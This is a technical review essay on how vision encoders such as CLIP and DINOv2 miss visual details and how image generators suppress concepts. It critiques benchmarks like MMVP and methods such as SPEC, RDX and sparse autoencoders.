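*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that larger models and more training data help with only two patterns, colour and state, and leave the other seven unsolved. The table supports this well for orientation, text, position and specific features, where no model got more than 4 of 15 pairs right. The support is weaker for viewpoint, where SigLIP and DFN got 8 right. SigLIP also got 8 on state, which the paper counts as improved.

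These counts are small, so a score of 4 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 52%. OpenAI's CLIP scored 8 on the colour pairs and its higher-resolution version scored 3, and it's hard to see why higher resolution would make colours harder to tell apart.

Size also doesn't explain which models did best. EVA02 has more than five times as many parameters as SigLIP or DFN but got 45 of 135 pairs right, compared with 51 for SigLIP and 53 for DFN. SigLIP uses a different training loss from the original CLIP, and DFN filters its training data differently. Either change may matter more than size, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effects.

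The way the researchers found their pairs probably also puts OpenAI's CLIP at a disadvantage. They selected pairs that this encoder confuses, although they later added some questions to fill out the patterns. Another encoder that confuses just as many pairs overall, but different ones, would do better on these. Part of the gap between OpenAI's CLIP and SigLIP may therefore come from this selection and not from any general improvement.

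### Whether CLIP's failures pass to the language model

To connect the two benchmarks, *Eyes Wide Shut?* compared each vision-language model's score on each pattern with CLIP's score on the same pattern. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP-type encoders. The paper takes this as evidence that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the models built on it.

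Each correlation is calculated from nine points, one per pattern, and each of CLIP's nine scores is based on 15 pairs. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.09 to 0.93 for InstructBLIP. There are enough data to suggest a relationship but too few to estimate its strength precisely.

A bigger problem is that some patterns may be hard for any vision model. Counting objects may be harder than naming a colour whatever encoder a system uses, and that alone would produce a correlation. Bard and Gemini, two closed systems from Google, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72, at least as high as InstructBLIP's, while GPT-4V's was only 0.31. The researchers suggest that closed systems may share CLIP's limitations. But nobody outside Google could confirm which encoder Bard and Gemini used, so shared difficulty explains their high correlations just as well.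 A more telling comparison would include models known to have no CLIP encoder, to see whether their failures follow CLIP's pattern less closely.

### How common the failures are

CLIP-blind pairs show that a failure exists but don't measure how often it happens. A million images form about 500 billion pairs. If only one pair in a billion met both thresholds, the search would still return 500, more than three times as many as the benchmark needed. The researchers also chose which pairs to use and which difference to ask about. A score of 24.7% on MMVP therefore doesn't mean that LLaVA-1.5 gets most questions about orientation or counting wrong.

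CLIP-blind pairs can suggest a failure, but to estimate how common it is, a researcher would sample images without looking at CLIP's embeddings. To measure how often a model gets orientation wrong, for example, the researcher could draw 1,000 random photographs of dogs, label the direction each dog faces and measure the model's accuracy.

The search also finds only pairs that CLIP confuses and DINOv2 separates. It misses pairs that both encoders confuse, and pairs that DINO confuses and CLIP separates, which Liu and colleagues also collected. A benchmark built only from CLIP's confusions therefore makes DINOv2 look like the solution.

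### Mixing the two encoders

The proposed remedy was to give the language model features from both encoders, which the researchers call a mixture of features. In the first version, they added the features together:

mixed features = α · CLIP + (1 − α) · DINOv2

They trained LLaVA with different values of α and measured its scores on MMVP and an instruction-following benchmark.

| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP | Instruction following |
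|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

Adding more DINOv2 features improved the MMVP score up to a point, but every increase made the model worse at following instructions. CLIP learned to match images with text, which probably makes its features easier for a language model to use.

The second version gives the language model both encoders' features instead of adding them together. Each encoder divides an image into patches and produces a vector for each patch. The model processes the two sets of vectors separately and then interleaves them in their original spatial order. With this design, LLaVA scored 16.7% on MMVP, and its instruction-following score was 82.8, slightly higher than before. The language model has to process 512 image vectors instead of 256, but that alone doesn't explain the gain, because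 LLaVA with higher-resolution images received 576 vectors from CLIP and scored only 6.0%.

The benefit was smaller for LLaVA-1.5. Interleaving raised its MMVP score from 24.7% to 31.3% at the same resolution, which is 10 more pairs out of 150. The model also did slightly better on a test of whether models claim to see objects that aren't there (86.7, up from 85.9). However, it got worse at answering questions about text in images (58.7, down from 61.3) and on MMBench, a general benchmark (65.4, down from 67.7). MMVP includes only pairs that DINOv2 separates, so adding DINOv2 should help most there. The mixed results on the other benchmarks better indicate what a user would notice.

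### The encoder or the language model

The mixture experiments also bear on whether CLIP causes the errors. When LLaVA used DINOv2 alone, its encoder clearly separated every pair in the benchmark, yet the model got only 13.4% of the pairs right, well below guessing. Evidently, an encoder can preserve a difference without the language model making good use of it. Poor instruction following may partly explain this result.

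Both LLaVA versions received 576 vectors per image from a CLIP encoder, but LLaVA-1.5 had a newer language model and more training data. It scored 18.7 points higher, a larger gain than either mixture produced with LLaVA. This is further evidence that CLIP had not discarded the differences completely, since changes elsewhere in the system could not otherwise have helped this much.

CLIP may have kept more information than the cosine similarity suggests. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* argued that two vectors can have a cosine above 0.95 and still differ in a direction that a later layer can use. The search also compared one vector per image, whereas LLaVA receives hundreds, one for each patch. Those patch vectors may retain information about a dog's head even if it barely affects the whole-image vector.

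*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with their own encoders on six tasks that depend mainly on vision, such as judging depth. In one task, the model must choose which of four points in one image corresponds to a point marked in another. The full model answers in words. The researchers read the encoder's answer directly from its features, without using the language model. The full models did much worse than their encoders and often did little better than chance.

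Fu and colleagues then considered three explanations. The first was that visual information fades as it passes through the language model, but when they read the answer from the visual features at every layer, they got about the same accuracy as from the encoder. The second was that the models misunderstood the prompt, but adding up to ten trainable vectors to it helped only a little. The third was that the language model has the information but doesn't use it. They retrained the encoder, the language model and the connection between them one at a time, and retraining the language model helped most. It also made the model attend more to the image and rely less on its usual answers.

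Those habits were also visible before retraining, when the models' multiple-choice answers resembled the ones they gave without seeing an image. Answering this way would produce a score below 25% on MMVP, although Fu and colleagues studied different tasks.

Their results don't rule out CLIP as the cause of the failures in MMVP. The study used tasks that the encoders do well on, so any shortfall had to come from elsewhere in the system, whereas MMVP starts from pairs where CLIP seems to do badly. An encoder could preserve depth but lose the number of legs on a chair. To find out whether CLIP preserves orientation, a researcher could train a simple classifier on its patch vectors and test it on new images. If the classifier reliably distinguished left from right, the language model would be at fault. If it failed, that would suggest the encoder is at fault, though a more complex classifier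 might still succeed.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, 2026) found that vision-language models hold reliable evidence internally but underuse it. Masking the image to emphasise the regions that the deeper layers had picked out improved accuracy in four model families without further training. Masking adds no visual information, so it could only have helped by making the models use what they already had.

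*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) traces models' errors to their representations. In three families of models, it identifies directions that stand for visual concepts and shows that changing them can make a model treat a red flower as blue. The more two concepts' directions overlapped, the more often certain errors occurred. These directions come from the whole vision-language model, so the overlap could arise in the encoder or later.

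On balance, the 2024 conclusion that CLIP is the bottleneck was too strong. CLIP-blind pairs work well for finding questions that a vision-language model gets wrong, but identifying the cause of each failure requires a separate test.

### Comparing encoders over a whole dataset

Pairs reveal isolated confusions, and somebody then has to work out what they have in common. Several methods from 2025 compare two encoders over a whole dataset and return groups of images. In *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia, 2025), the method is SPEC, which starts with a table of similarities for each encoder. With n images, the table K has n rows and n columns, and each entry is the similarity of two images, for example their cosine. SPEC subtracts one table from the other:

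Λ = (K₁ − K₂) / n

Two encoders can be compared by subtracting their tables of similarities between images, because both tables refer to the same images. Subtracting their coordinates wouldn't work, since the coordinates mean different things and may differ in number.

Suppose there are four photographs, a left-facing dog, a right-facing dog and two cats. Both encoders give the two cats a similarity of 1 and every dog–cat pair a similarity of 0. Encoder A gives the two dogs a similarity of 1, and encoder B gives them 0.4. Subtracting B's table from A's and dividing by four leaves only the disagreement:

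| | Left-facing dog | Right-facing dog | First cat | Second cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing dog | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Right-facing dog | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SPEC then finds the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the vectors that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (0.15, 0.15, 0, 0), so this vector is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.15. Its non-zero entries correspond to the two dogs, which A groups together more tightly than B does. The vector (1, −1, 0, 0) is also an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of −0.15, and the dogs' entries have opposite signs because B separates them. The cats have entries of zero because the encoders agree about them.

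On a real dataset, SPEC takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and shows the images with the largest entries in each. Jalali and colleagues prove that if encoder 1 separates a group from all other images and encoder 2 groups it only weakly, an eigenvector with a sufficiently large eigenvalue will put little weight on images outside the group.

Eigenvalues also depend on the size of the group, which matters for blind spots. Suppose m of the n images have a similarity of a to each other in one encoder and b in the other, and the encoders agree on everything else. The largest eigenvalue is then

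(a − b)(m − 1) / n

If 200 images out of 10,000 have a similarity of 1 to each other in one encoder and 0.4 in the other, this value is 0.012. If the encoders differ by only 0.05 on half of the dataset, it is 0.025. SPEC would therefore list a slight disagreement about 5,000 images before a large one about 200. Like overall accuracy, it can hide a rare problem, though a researcher can look further down the list or run the method on a narrower set of images.

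Finding the eigenvectors of an n × n matrix directly takes a number of steps proportional to n³, or about 10¹⁸ for a million images. Jalali and colleagues show that a much smaller matrix, whose size depends on the number of coordinates in the embeddings, has the same non-zero eigenvalues. With 1,000 coordinates per encoder, a million images take roughly 4 × 10¹² steps, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of images.

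### What SPEC found in CLIP and DINOv2

To check SPEC on a known difference, Jalali and colleagues took images from ten ImageNet classes and printed various words across them. Earlier work had shown that CLIP often responds to such text instead of the object. Consistent with this, SPEC's main groups showed that CLIP grouped the images by the printed word and DINOv2 by visual content. In another test, on dog breeds, DINOv2 mostly grouped the images by breed and CLIP by the animals' gestures. This seems slightly at odds with the idea that CLIP fails to capture how a dog is positioned, though a gesture such as lying down is different from facing left.

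Neither encoder is wrong in these examples. SPEC finds differences between encoders, but whether a difference is a blind spot depends on the task. Someone sorting photographs by subject would call CLIP's sensitivity to printed words a fault, while someone looking for road signs might prefer it.

Jalali and colleagues also used the method to change CLIP, by continuing its training with a penalty on the largest eigenvalue, ignoring sign, of the difference between CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP then grouped the test images by content instead of by the printed words. A simple classifier trained on its embeddings reached 73.93% on ImageNet, up from 67.20% for standard CLIP, which closed more than half of the gap to DINOv2's 78.99%.

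Some of that gain may come from additional training on ImageNet, since the comparison is with standard CLIP, not a CLIP trained for longer without the penalty. Moving CLIP closer to DINOv2 could also remove abilities that DINOv2 lacks, such as recognising text, and ImageNet accuracy would not reveal that loss.

### Representational Difference Explanations

SPEC compares similarities directly, which is a problem when one encoder's similarities run higher overall than another's. Jalali and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the scale of each similarity measure. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) avoids it by using ranks. For each image, its method, RDX, sorts all the others from nearest to farthest in each encoder's space and uses each one's place in that order as its distance from the image.

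RDX then emphasises disagreements about close neighbours. Suppose one image is another's nearest neighbour in encoder A and its 101st nearest in encoder B. A second image is in 500th place in A and 600th in B. The rank changes by 100 both times, but only the first change suggests that A considers two images alike and B doesn't. RDX therefore divides the change by the smaller of the two ranks:

G = tanh( γ · (d_A − d_B) / min(d_A, d_B) )

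The ratio is −100 in the first case and −0.2 in the second. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it approaches those limits. RDX groups images with strongly negative values and shows each group as a grid of 9 to 25 images.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on differences they had created. They trained two networks on handwritten digits, some flipped vertically. One learned to give flipped digits their usual labels, and the other learned separate labels for them. RDX's grids showed that the first network mixed flipped and normal digits while the second separated them. In another test, they described bird photographs by 112 properties and then deleted one, spotted wings. For the reduced descriptions, RDX returned a grid that mixed birds with spotted and unspotted wings.

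Older methods that explain each model separately mostly missed these differences. They describe a concept by the images that activate it most, which tend to be clear examples that both models handle the same way. In one comparison of two digit classifiers with accuracies of 94% and 98%, one of these methods produced almost identical grids of images for both. RDX showed the unusual 3s, 5s and 8s that the weaker classifier confused.

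Kondapaneni and colleagues also score each method by the share of image pairs in its grids that are closer in one encoder than in the other. They advise against relying on this score alone, because two methods can get the same score with very different grids. RDX scored highest throughout, but it is the only method that searches for such pairs, so the tests with planted differences are better evidence.

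A high similarity doesn't prove a loss of information, so before comparing two encoders, RDX can optionally apply a linear transformation to one of them to bring its similarities as close as possible to the other's. This removes differences that come only from how strongly each encoder weights a property it has kept. After this step, DINOv2 still separated tan gibbons from gibbons with white fur on their chins, which its predecessor, DINO, mixed together. This is stronger evidence of a real difference than a comparison of two cosine similarities would be.

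RDX stores a distance for every pair of images, which limits it to fairly small collections. A million images would need a trillion distances, and Kondapaneni and colleagues used up to about 5,000 images. The groups RDX finds also don't always reflect differences in performance. In a test on maple species, only some of them corresponded to differences in classification accuracy, so an encoder may arrange images differently without doing any worse on the task.

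### A shared dictionary for several encoders

SPEC and RDX compare two encoders at a time and return unnamed groups. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for concepts in several encoders at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a concept, and a person works out its meaning by looking at the images that activate it most. An ordinary SAE learns a dictionary for one encoder, so concept 12 in CLIP's dictionary does not correspond to concept 12 in DINOv2's.

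A universal SAE gives the concepts the same numbers in every encoder. Each encoder i has its own network for turning its features Aᵢ into a list of concept strengths, Z, and its own dictionary Dᵢ for turning Z back into features. Training picks one encoder at random, computes Z from its features and uses Z to reconstruct the features of all the encoders. It minimises the total error,

Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − Z Dⱼ‖

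where j runs over the encoders. If concept 12 stands for dog faces when Z comes from DINOv2, it must also help to reconstruct the other encoders' features of dog faces.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 concepts on three encoders. These were DINOv2, SigLIP and a network trained on ImageNet labels. To see whether the encoders share a concept, they counted how often it became active in each and computed

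H = −(1 / log 3) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is encoder i's share of all the activations. H is 1 if the concept is equally common in all three encoders and 0 if it appears in only one. If two encoders share it equally and the third never uses it, H is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63.

More than 1,000 concepts had values near 1, including colours, dog faces and open animal mouths. A second cluster lay around 0.6, which fits concepts that two of the encoders share. Few concepts had values below 0.2. Those from DINOv2 included lines converging in the distance, tilted scenes and the corners of box-shaped objects, while those from SigLIP included concepts that respond to both an object and its written name.

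A high H doesn't guarantee that the encoders respond to the same images, because each could activate the concept equally often on different ones. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often all three encoders activated a concept at the same place in the same image. The other two encoders shared 26.6% of DINOv2's activations, 34.4% of SigLIP's and 32.6% of those from the network trained on labels, so DINOv2 differs most from the others.

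The DINOv2-only concepts may not be blind spots in SigLIP. The lines and tilted scenes resemble MMVP's viewpoint and perspective pattern, but SigLIP got 8 of the 15 viewpoint pairs right, one of its better results, so it evidently retains some of that information. The dictionary may represent it through other concepts or leave it out of SigLIP's reconstruction.

Universal SAEs also favour shared concepts, because a concept that helps reconstruct the activations of three encoders reduces the total error more than one that helps with a single encoder. Finding few concepts specific to one encoder is therefore weak evidence that the encoders are similar. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the universal dictionary with dictionaries trained separately for each encoder, and only 23% to 38% of the concepts had a reasonably close match. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate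 training misses. The low overlap could also mean that the concepts depend heavily on how the SAE is trained, which would make it risky to treat any single dictionary as a complete account of what an encoder represents.

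## Counting the concepts that image generators suppress or exaggerate, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can also use an SAE's dictionary to compare two sets of images. If a concept is active in 300 of 10,000 real photographs but in only five of 10,000 generated ones, the generator probably leaves something out, and researchers can identify it from the photographs that activate the concept most. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Bohacek and colleagues made this comparison for 32,000 concepts and four image generators. Unlike Bau and colleagues' segmentation network, this method needs no fixed list of object classes.

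### How a sparse autoencoder learns concepts

An SAE has two parts, a network Ψ that turns an embedding into a list of concept strengths and a dictionary D that holds one vector for each concept. Multiplying each vector by its strength and adding up the results should give back the original embedding. If A is a table with one embedding per row, training solves

min ‖A − Ψ(A)D‖², subject to Ψ(A) ≥ 0 and at most k non-zero strengths per row

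The limit k is necessary because the dictionary has far more entries than an embedding has coordinates, so there are many ways to write the same embedding. Suppose a dictionary has entries for dog (1, 0), snow (0, 1) and sofa (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 × dog + 1.6 × snow, and also 2 × sofa. With k = 1, only sofa reconstructs it exactly. The photograph might still show a dog in the snow, so people inspect the images that activate a concept before they name it.

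An ordinary SAE can place its dictionary entries anywhere, and their final positions depend partly on the random numbers that start the training. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different concepts. Bohacek and colleagues reduced this problem with an archetypal SAE, which adds the constraint

D = WA, where W ≥ 0 and each row of W adds up to 1

Every entry is then a weighted average of real embeddings. Fel and colleagues describe the same constraint as keeping each entry in the convex hull of the real activations, the region that a tight wrapping around them would enclose. If the only real embeddings were (1, 0) and (0, 1), an entry could be at (0.5, 0.5) but not at (1, −1). A more stable dictionary may still miss concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every kind of SAE makes assumptions about how a network stores concepts, and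 that these assumptions affect which concepts the SAE can detect.

The embeddings in A came from ImageNet photographs, each of which DINOv2 turns into 261 vectors. According to a project description on Ecosyste.ms, 256 of them represent patches in a 16 × 16 grid, one represents the whole image, and four are auxiliary. Training the released model, *RA-SAE-DINOv2-32k*, took 50 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, and each vector could activate at most five concepts. Because the dictionary contains only averages of ImageNet embeddings, it may have no entry for content that ImageNet lacks. A generator that omitted such content would not get a bad score for it.

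### A generated twin for each photograph

Bohacek and colleagues sampled 10,000 image-caption pairs from a filtered release of LAION-5B, a collection of billions of such pairs from the web. They gave each caption to Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, so every real image had one generated counterpart from each model. LAION stands in for the training data of all four models.

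The twins match only as far as the caption describes the photograph. Suppose a picture of a garden includes a bird feeder, but the caption reads "our garden in May". A good generator could reasonably leave out the feeder, and the feeder concept would still lose some activation. Bohacek and colleagues attribute some of the largest differences between twins to vague or noisy captions. According to a third-party summary of the published version, they had a vision-language model check 200 images with large differences, and 56.3% were real failures to draw what a clear caption described. That isn't a whole number of images out of 200, so a detail of the summary may be wrong, but the result still suggests that captions explain a large share of the differences.

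The settings may also matter. Three of the models ran with a guidance strength of 7.5 and Kandinsky with 4.0. Stronger guidance tends to reduce variety, so weaker guidance might have suppressed fewer concepts. All images were 512 pixels wide, which may have made PixArt's images worse because the version used was intended for 1,024 pixels.

The score compares how strongly concept k is active in the two sets. If ξₖ(x) is its activation in a real image x and ξₖ(x′) its activation in a generated image x′, then

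δ(k) = σ( [mean ξₖ(x′) − mean ξₖ(x)] / T ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The main analysis sets the temperature T to 0.8. Equal averages give a score of 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

Their preprint is inconsistent about the sign of the difference. It treats ξ as an energy, a quantity from physics that is low when something is probable, and makes the probability of a concept in a set of images proportional to exp(−Σ ξₖ), so more activation means a lower probability. It equates δ with a ratio of these probabilities, but that ratio falls when the formula for δ above rises. One appendix also subtracts the generated average from the real one. The summary of the published version repeats the conflicting definition. The discussion of results follows the formula for δ, treating low activation in the generated images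 as suppression, and the example images fit this reading.

The two expressions also differ in scale, because the formula averages over the images and the probability ratio sums over them. With 10,000 images, an average gap of 0.001 becomes a total of 10, which σ turns into 0.99995. A score of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean a concept is nine times less likely in generated images. Bohacek and colleagues prove in another appendix that the score still ranks concepts correctly by the size of the gap.

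### How large a gap the score needs

For δ to reach 0.1, the gap divided by T must be −2.197, so the average activation has to fall by 1.76. The preprint mentions values of up to 10 for a few concepts. It calls these values of δ, but δ can't exceed 1, so they are probably activations. Suppose that a concept is active in 1% of the real images, with a strength of 10, and in none of the generated ones. Its average in the real images is 0.1, which gives

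δ = σ(−0.1 / 0.8) = 0.47

The score is close to neutral even though the generator never produces the concept. At a strength of 10, a concept would have to appear in 17.6% of the real images and in none of the generated ones to reach the cut-off. Few concepts can be that common, because an image has 261 vectors with at most five active concepts each, so it can activate at most 1,305 of the 32,000 concepts. On average, a concept is therefore active in at most 4.1% of images.

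Bohacek and colleagues nevertheless report many scores near both ends of the scale, so their calculation probably includes a step that the formula leaves out. Their preprint says that the temperature applies "during normalization" but doesn't define the normalisation, and the model card for the released SAE doesn't mention one. They also don't explain how they combine a concept's 261 activations into one number per image.

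These choices can determine whether a concept counts as suppressed. The table compares four possible rules using a hypothetical concept that fills 20 patches, with a strength of 10, in 1% of the real images and none of the generated ones.

| Activation of the concept in an image | Gap | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 261 vectors | Difference of the two averages | 0.498 |
| Strongest of the 261 | Difference of the two averages | 0.469 |
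| Strongest of the 261 | Difference divided by the sum of the two averages | 0.223 |
| Sum over all 261 vectors | Difference of the two averages | 0.076 |

Only the last rule would flag the concept. It would also favour content that fills much of the picture, such as a background texture, over small objects. Under the third rule, no concept could score below 0.223, because complete absence always gives a gap of −1.

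Another option would be to divide each gap by the standard deviation of all 32,000 gaps. If the gaps followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 2,500 concepts would pass one of the cut-offs however good the generator was. The preprint gives no count of suppressed or exaggerated concepts, and such a count would be hard to interpret without knowing the normalisation rule. The ranking is easier to use, since a researcher can start with the most suppressed concepts and look at the images.

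The sample size is a smaller concern for a concept like the one in the example. Its average activation of 0.1 has a standard error of only 0.01, and the loss would be obvious from the raw counts, since the concept appears in 100 real images and no generated ones. Bohacek and colleagues derive a looser bound on the sampling error of δ, which covers the worst case. For activations between 0 and 10, the error is below about 0.034 with 95% probability, and that limit is slightly more than the 0.031 by which the lost concept moved the score.

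### What the four generators suppress and exaggerate

The scores of all four generators were skewed towards suppression. Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution and negative if the longer tail is on the left. It was −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, −0.40 for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, and −0.23 for Kandinsky. The generators therefore seem more prone to strong omissions than to strong exaggerations. Some of this skew may come from the captions, which leave out many details in the real photographs.

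Bohacek and colleagues correlated the generators' scores across all concepts to see whether the generators share blind spots. Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with version 2.1's, 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. They conclude that some blind spots are common to all the models, probably because of the data, and that others are specific to one model.

The two lower correlations are weak evidence of shared blind spots, because every score uses the same 10,000 real images. Suppose two generators are perfect, so their averages differ from the real ones only through sampling noise. A concept that happens to be unusually common in the real sample will then look suppressed in both. If the noise is equal and independent in the three sets of images, the two generators' gaps will have a correlation of 0.5. Comparing each generator with a separate set of real images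 would remove this effect. The correlation of 0.82 is too high for this explanation alone, and it fits the similar design and training of the two Stable Diffusion models.

The named examples are easier to interpret.

| Concept | Direction | Generators |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white areas of documents | Suppressed | All four |
| Pan | Suppressed | Kandinsky only |
| Bird feeder | Suppressed | Kandinsky, but not Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
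| Glossy DVD disc | Suppressed | Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not Kandinsky |
| Shadow under an animal | Exaggerated | All four |

The generators also exaggerated wooden backgrounds and palm trees. Bohacek and colleagues looked for a concept that only one generator exaggerated but found no clear example.

They named the concepts by hand, using the images with the highest activations and maps of where in each image the concept was active. They also tried to automate the naming with ChatGPT-4o. When they gave it a picture of a ring on a wooden surface, with a heat map over the wood, it described the ring. Explaining the heat map in more detail didn't help. It identified the wood only when they masked the rest of the picture, and masking also worked for a range of other concepts. An automatic description of a suppressed concept could easily name the wrong part of the image.

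A single dictionary entry may also cover only part of what people would call a concept. In a Goodfire blog post, Fel, Kowal and Byun argue that most concepts in vision models have several dimensions. A tree, for example, can be a sapling or a redwood, bare or in leaf. If a generator draws trees at the right rate but too many of them are palms, a count of dictionary entries might show one exaggerated concept and several suppressed ones, although they all reflect the same shift toward palms.

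### Rare concepts and combinations

Bohacek and colleagues compared each concept's score with the number of real images that activated it. Gaps tended to be small for common concepts and larger for rare ones, especially those that were suppressed. The team infers that many blind spots come from content that is rare in the training data and suggests giving such data more weight.

This explanation is plausible, but rare concepts also have noisier scores. If a concept appears in three of every 10,000 images on average, a perfect generator would still miss it in about 5% of 10,000-image sets. Among 5,000 such concepts, about 250 would appear missing. Bau and colleagues measured this kind of noise by comparing two sets of real images, and the same check would help here.

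The pattern is further evidence of an unstated normalisation. With raw averages, a concept can't lose more activation than it had, so the rarest concepts could have only the smallest gaps on the suppressed side, but Bohacek and colleagues report the opposite.

Scores for single concepts can't reveal missing combinations. Suppose half of the real images show dogs, half show snow and a quarter show both. A generator that draws dogs in half of its images and snow in the other half would still score 0.5 for each concept. Bohacek and colleagues looked for such problems with the matrix ZᵀZ, where Z contains the concept strengths of every image. Each entry measures how strongly two concepts occur together.

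The generators activated about as many pairs of concepts as the real images did, but a substantial share of the pairs were different. The main patterns of co-occurrence also only partly matched. This could help explain why generators do poorly on scenes with several objects, although the analysis doesn't link particular pairs to particular failures. With 32,000 concepts there are about 512 million possible pairs, and 10,000 images can give reliable estimates for only a small fraction of them.

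### Preference tuning and copied images

Bohacek and colleagues also compared the same concept strengths within each pair of twins, using the distance ‖ξ(x′) − ξ(x)‖. They used this distance to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator to favour images that people preferred over alternatives. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a lower median distance with DPO than without it, and the distances varied less. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that DPO indirectly brings the generated concepts closer to those in real images.

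DPO could lower the distance by removing wrong details without adding missing ones, so a lower distance doesn't show that suppressed concepts came back. An image with concepts as strong as its twin's but entirely different would be 1.41 times as far from the twin as an image that activated no concepts. Comparing δ for each concept before and after DPO would test more directly whether suppressed concepts came back.

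Very small distances can also be a bad sign. Among the closest twins, Bohacek and colleagues found generated images that repeated fixed visual templates, such as the outline of a piece of clothing, which they interpret as copies of training images. The real twins come from LAION, so the generators may well have seen them during training. But simple product pictures can look alike without copying. To confirm that a generator memorised an image, a researcher would need to find the original in its training data and show that the match is closer than the caption alone would produce.

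### Asking for the missing concept

The averages come from captions that may not mention the concept, so Bohacek and colleagues also prompted the generators directly for two suppressed concepts. ChatGPT-4o wrote 50 prompts for each concept, and the generators produced five images per prompt. The researchers used the SAE to rank the images by how strongly each showed the concept, then reviewed every image.

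Kandinsky sometimes drew a string or a holder but generally failed to draw a complete bird feeder, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw one. Kandinsky could draw DVD discs, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a round hole and rarely the glossy disc around it. These results are stronger evidence than the δ scores because they come from new images, the prompts name the missing object, and in each case the prompts worked with the other generator.

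The test covers only two of 32,000 concepts, both chosen as examples of suppression, and the preprint gives no success rates. It therefore doesn't show how often generators fail when prompted for a low-scoring concept. Testing a random sample of 50 suppressed concepts and 50 neutral ones, with reviewers who don't know which are which, would measure this much better.

### Whether the generator could draw it

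Kandinsky's failures could mean that it never learned what a bird feeder looks like, or that it learned this without connecting the image to the words. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) studied this distinction. It defines the reachability of a combination of concepts as the share of images that contain the combination when a researcher tries to produce it with a given method. A combination can therefore have low reachability by prompting but high reachability by another method.

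Their other method is steering, which adds a vector v to the generator's internal calculation. During training, a diffusion model learns to predict the noise that researchers have added to an image. To find v, they take images of the target and minimise

mean ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, y, v)‖²

where ε is the added noise, ε_θ the model's prediction, xₜ the noisy image at step t and y a starting prompt. Only v changes, and the model's weights stay fixed. Adding v to the text embedding or to a middle layer of the network then pushes new images towards the target.

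Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues controlled what the models had seen by training them on pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another. The pictures covered 54 combinations of shapes and colours, with 1,000 images of each. The researchers then made some concepts scarce, removed details from captions, or made two concepts always appear together.

Even minor defects in the data made prompts much less effective, while steering often still worked. Reachability rose sharply once the number of images containing a concept passed a low threshold that was similar across concepts. The result also depended on where in the network the vector was added. Steering was unreliable mainly when the training captions never mentioned a property, in which case the models also failed to separate it from other properties.

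These experiments support rarity as a cause of suppression but suggest that some suppressed concepts need better captions or controls rather than more images. They include tests on Stable Diffusion and on CelebA's face photographs, though most of the detailed evidence comes from the simple shapes. In one example, Stable Diffusion failed to draw a person walking left, which Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tentatively attribute to captions that leave out the direction.

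The bird feeder tests used prompts, so they show that users have difficulty getting Kandinsky to draw bird feeders, not that it has no representation of them. A researcher could optimise a steering vector on photographs of bird feeders and check whether Kandinsky then draws them in new scenes. The experiment would need a control, such as an object absent from the training data, because the vector itself might carry some information about the target. Failed steering wouldn't prove that the concept was absent, since a vector at another layer might work.

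The distinction makes little difference to someone who wants a picture of a bird feeder today, but it matters to a developer, who might otherwise collect thousands of photographs to teach the model something it already represents.

### Rare features inside a generator

Another approach looks for features that a generator represents but seldom uses. *RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a Matryoshka SAE on the generator's own activations instead of DINOv2's embeddings. This type of SAE learns to reconstruct the activations under several limits on the number of active concepts. The strictest limit tends to produce broad concepts, and looser limits add detail. *RAIGen* uses only the broad concepts, because the detailed ones often split a single attribute into many parts.

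The method generates many images from one prompt, such as a request for a doctor, and gives each concept a score

s = d × (1 − ν)

where ν is the share of images in which the concept is active. To get d, the method averages the CLIP embeddings of the images, weighted by how strongly each activates the concept, and measures the cosine distance from the average of all the images. Both quantities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A concept with ν = 0.05 and d = 0.8 scores 0.76. A concept that is even rarer, with ν = 0.01, but barely changes the picture, with d = 0.1, scores only 0.10. Without d, the top of the list could fill up with meaningless noise. Concepts that scored highly for doctors included female doctors and doctors in suits.

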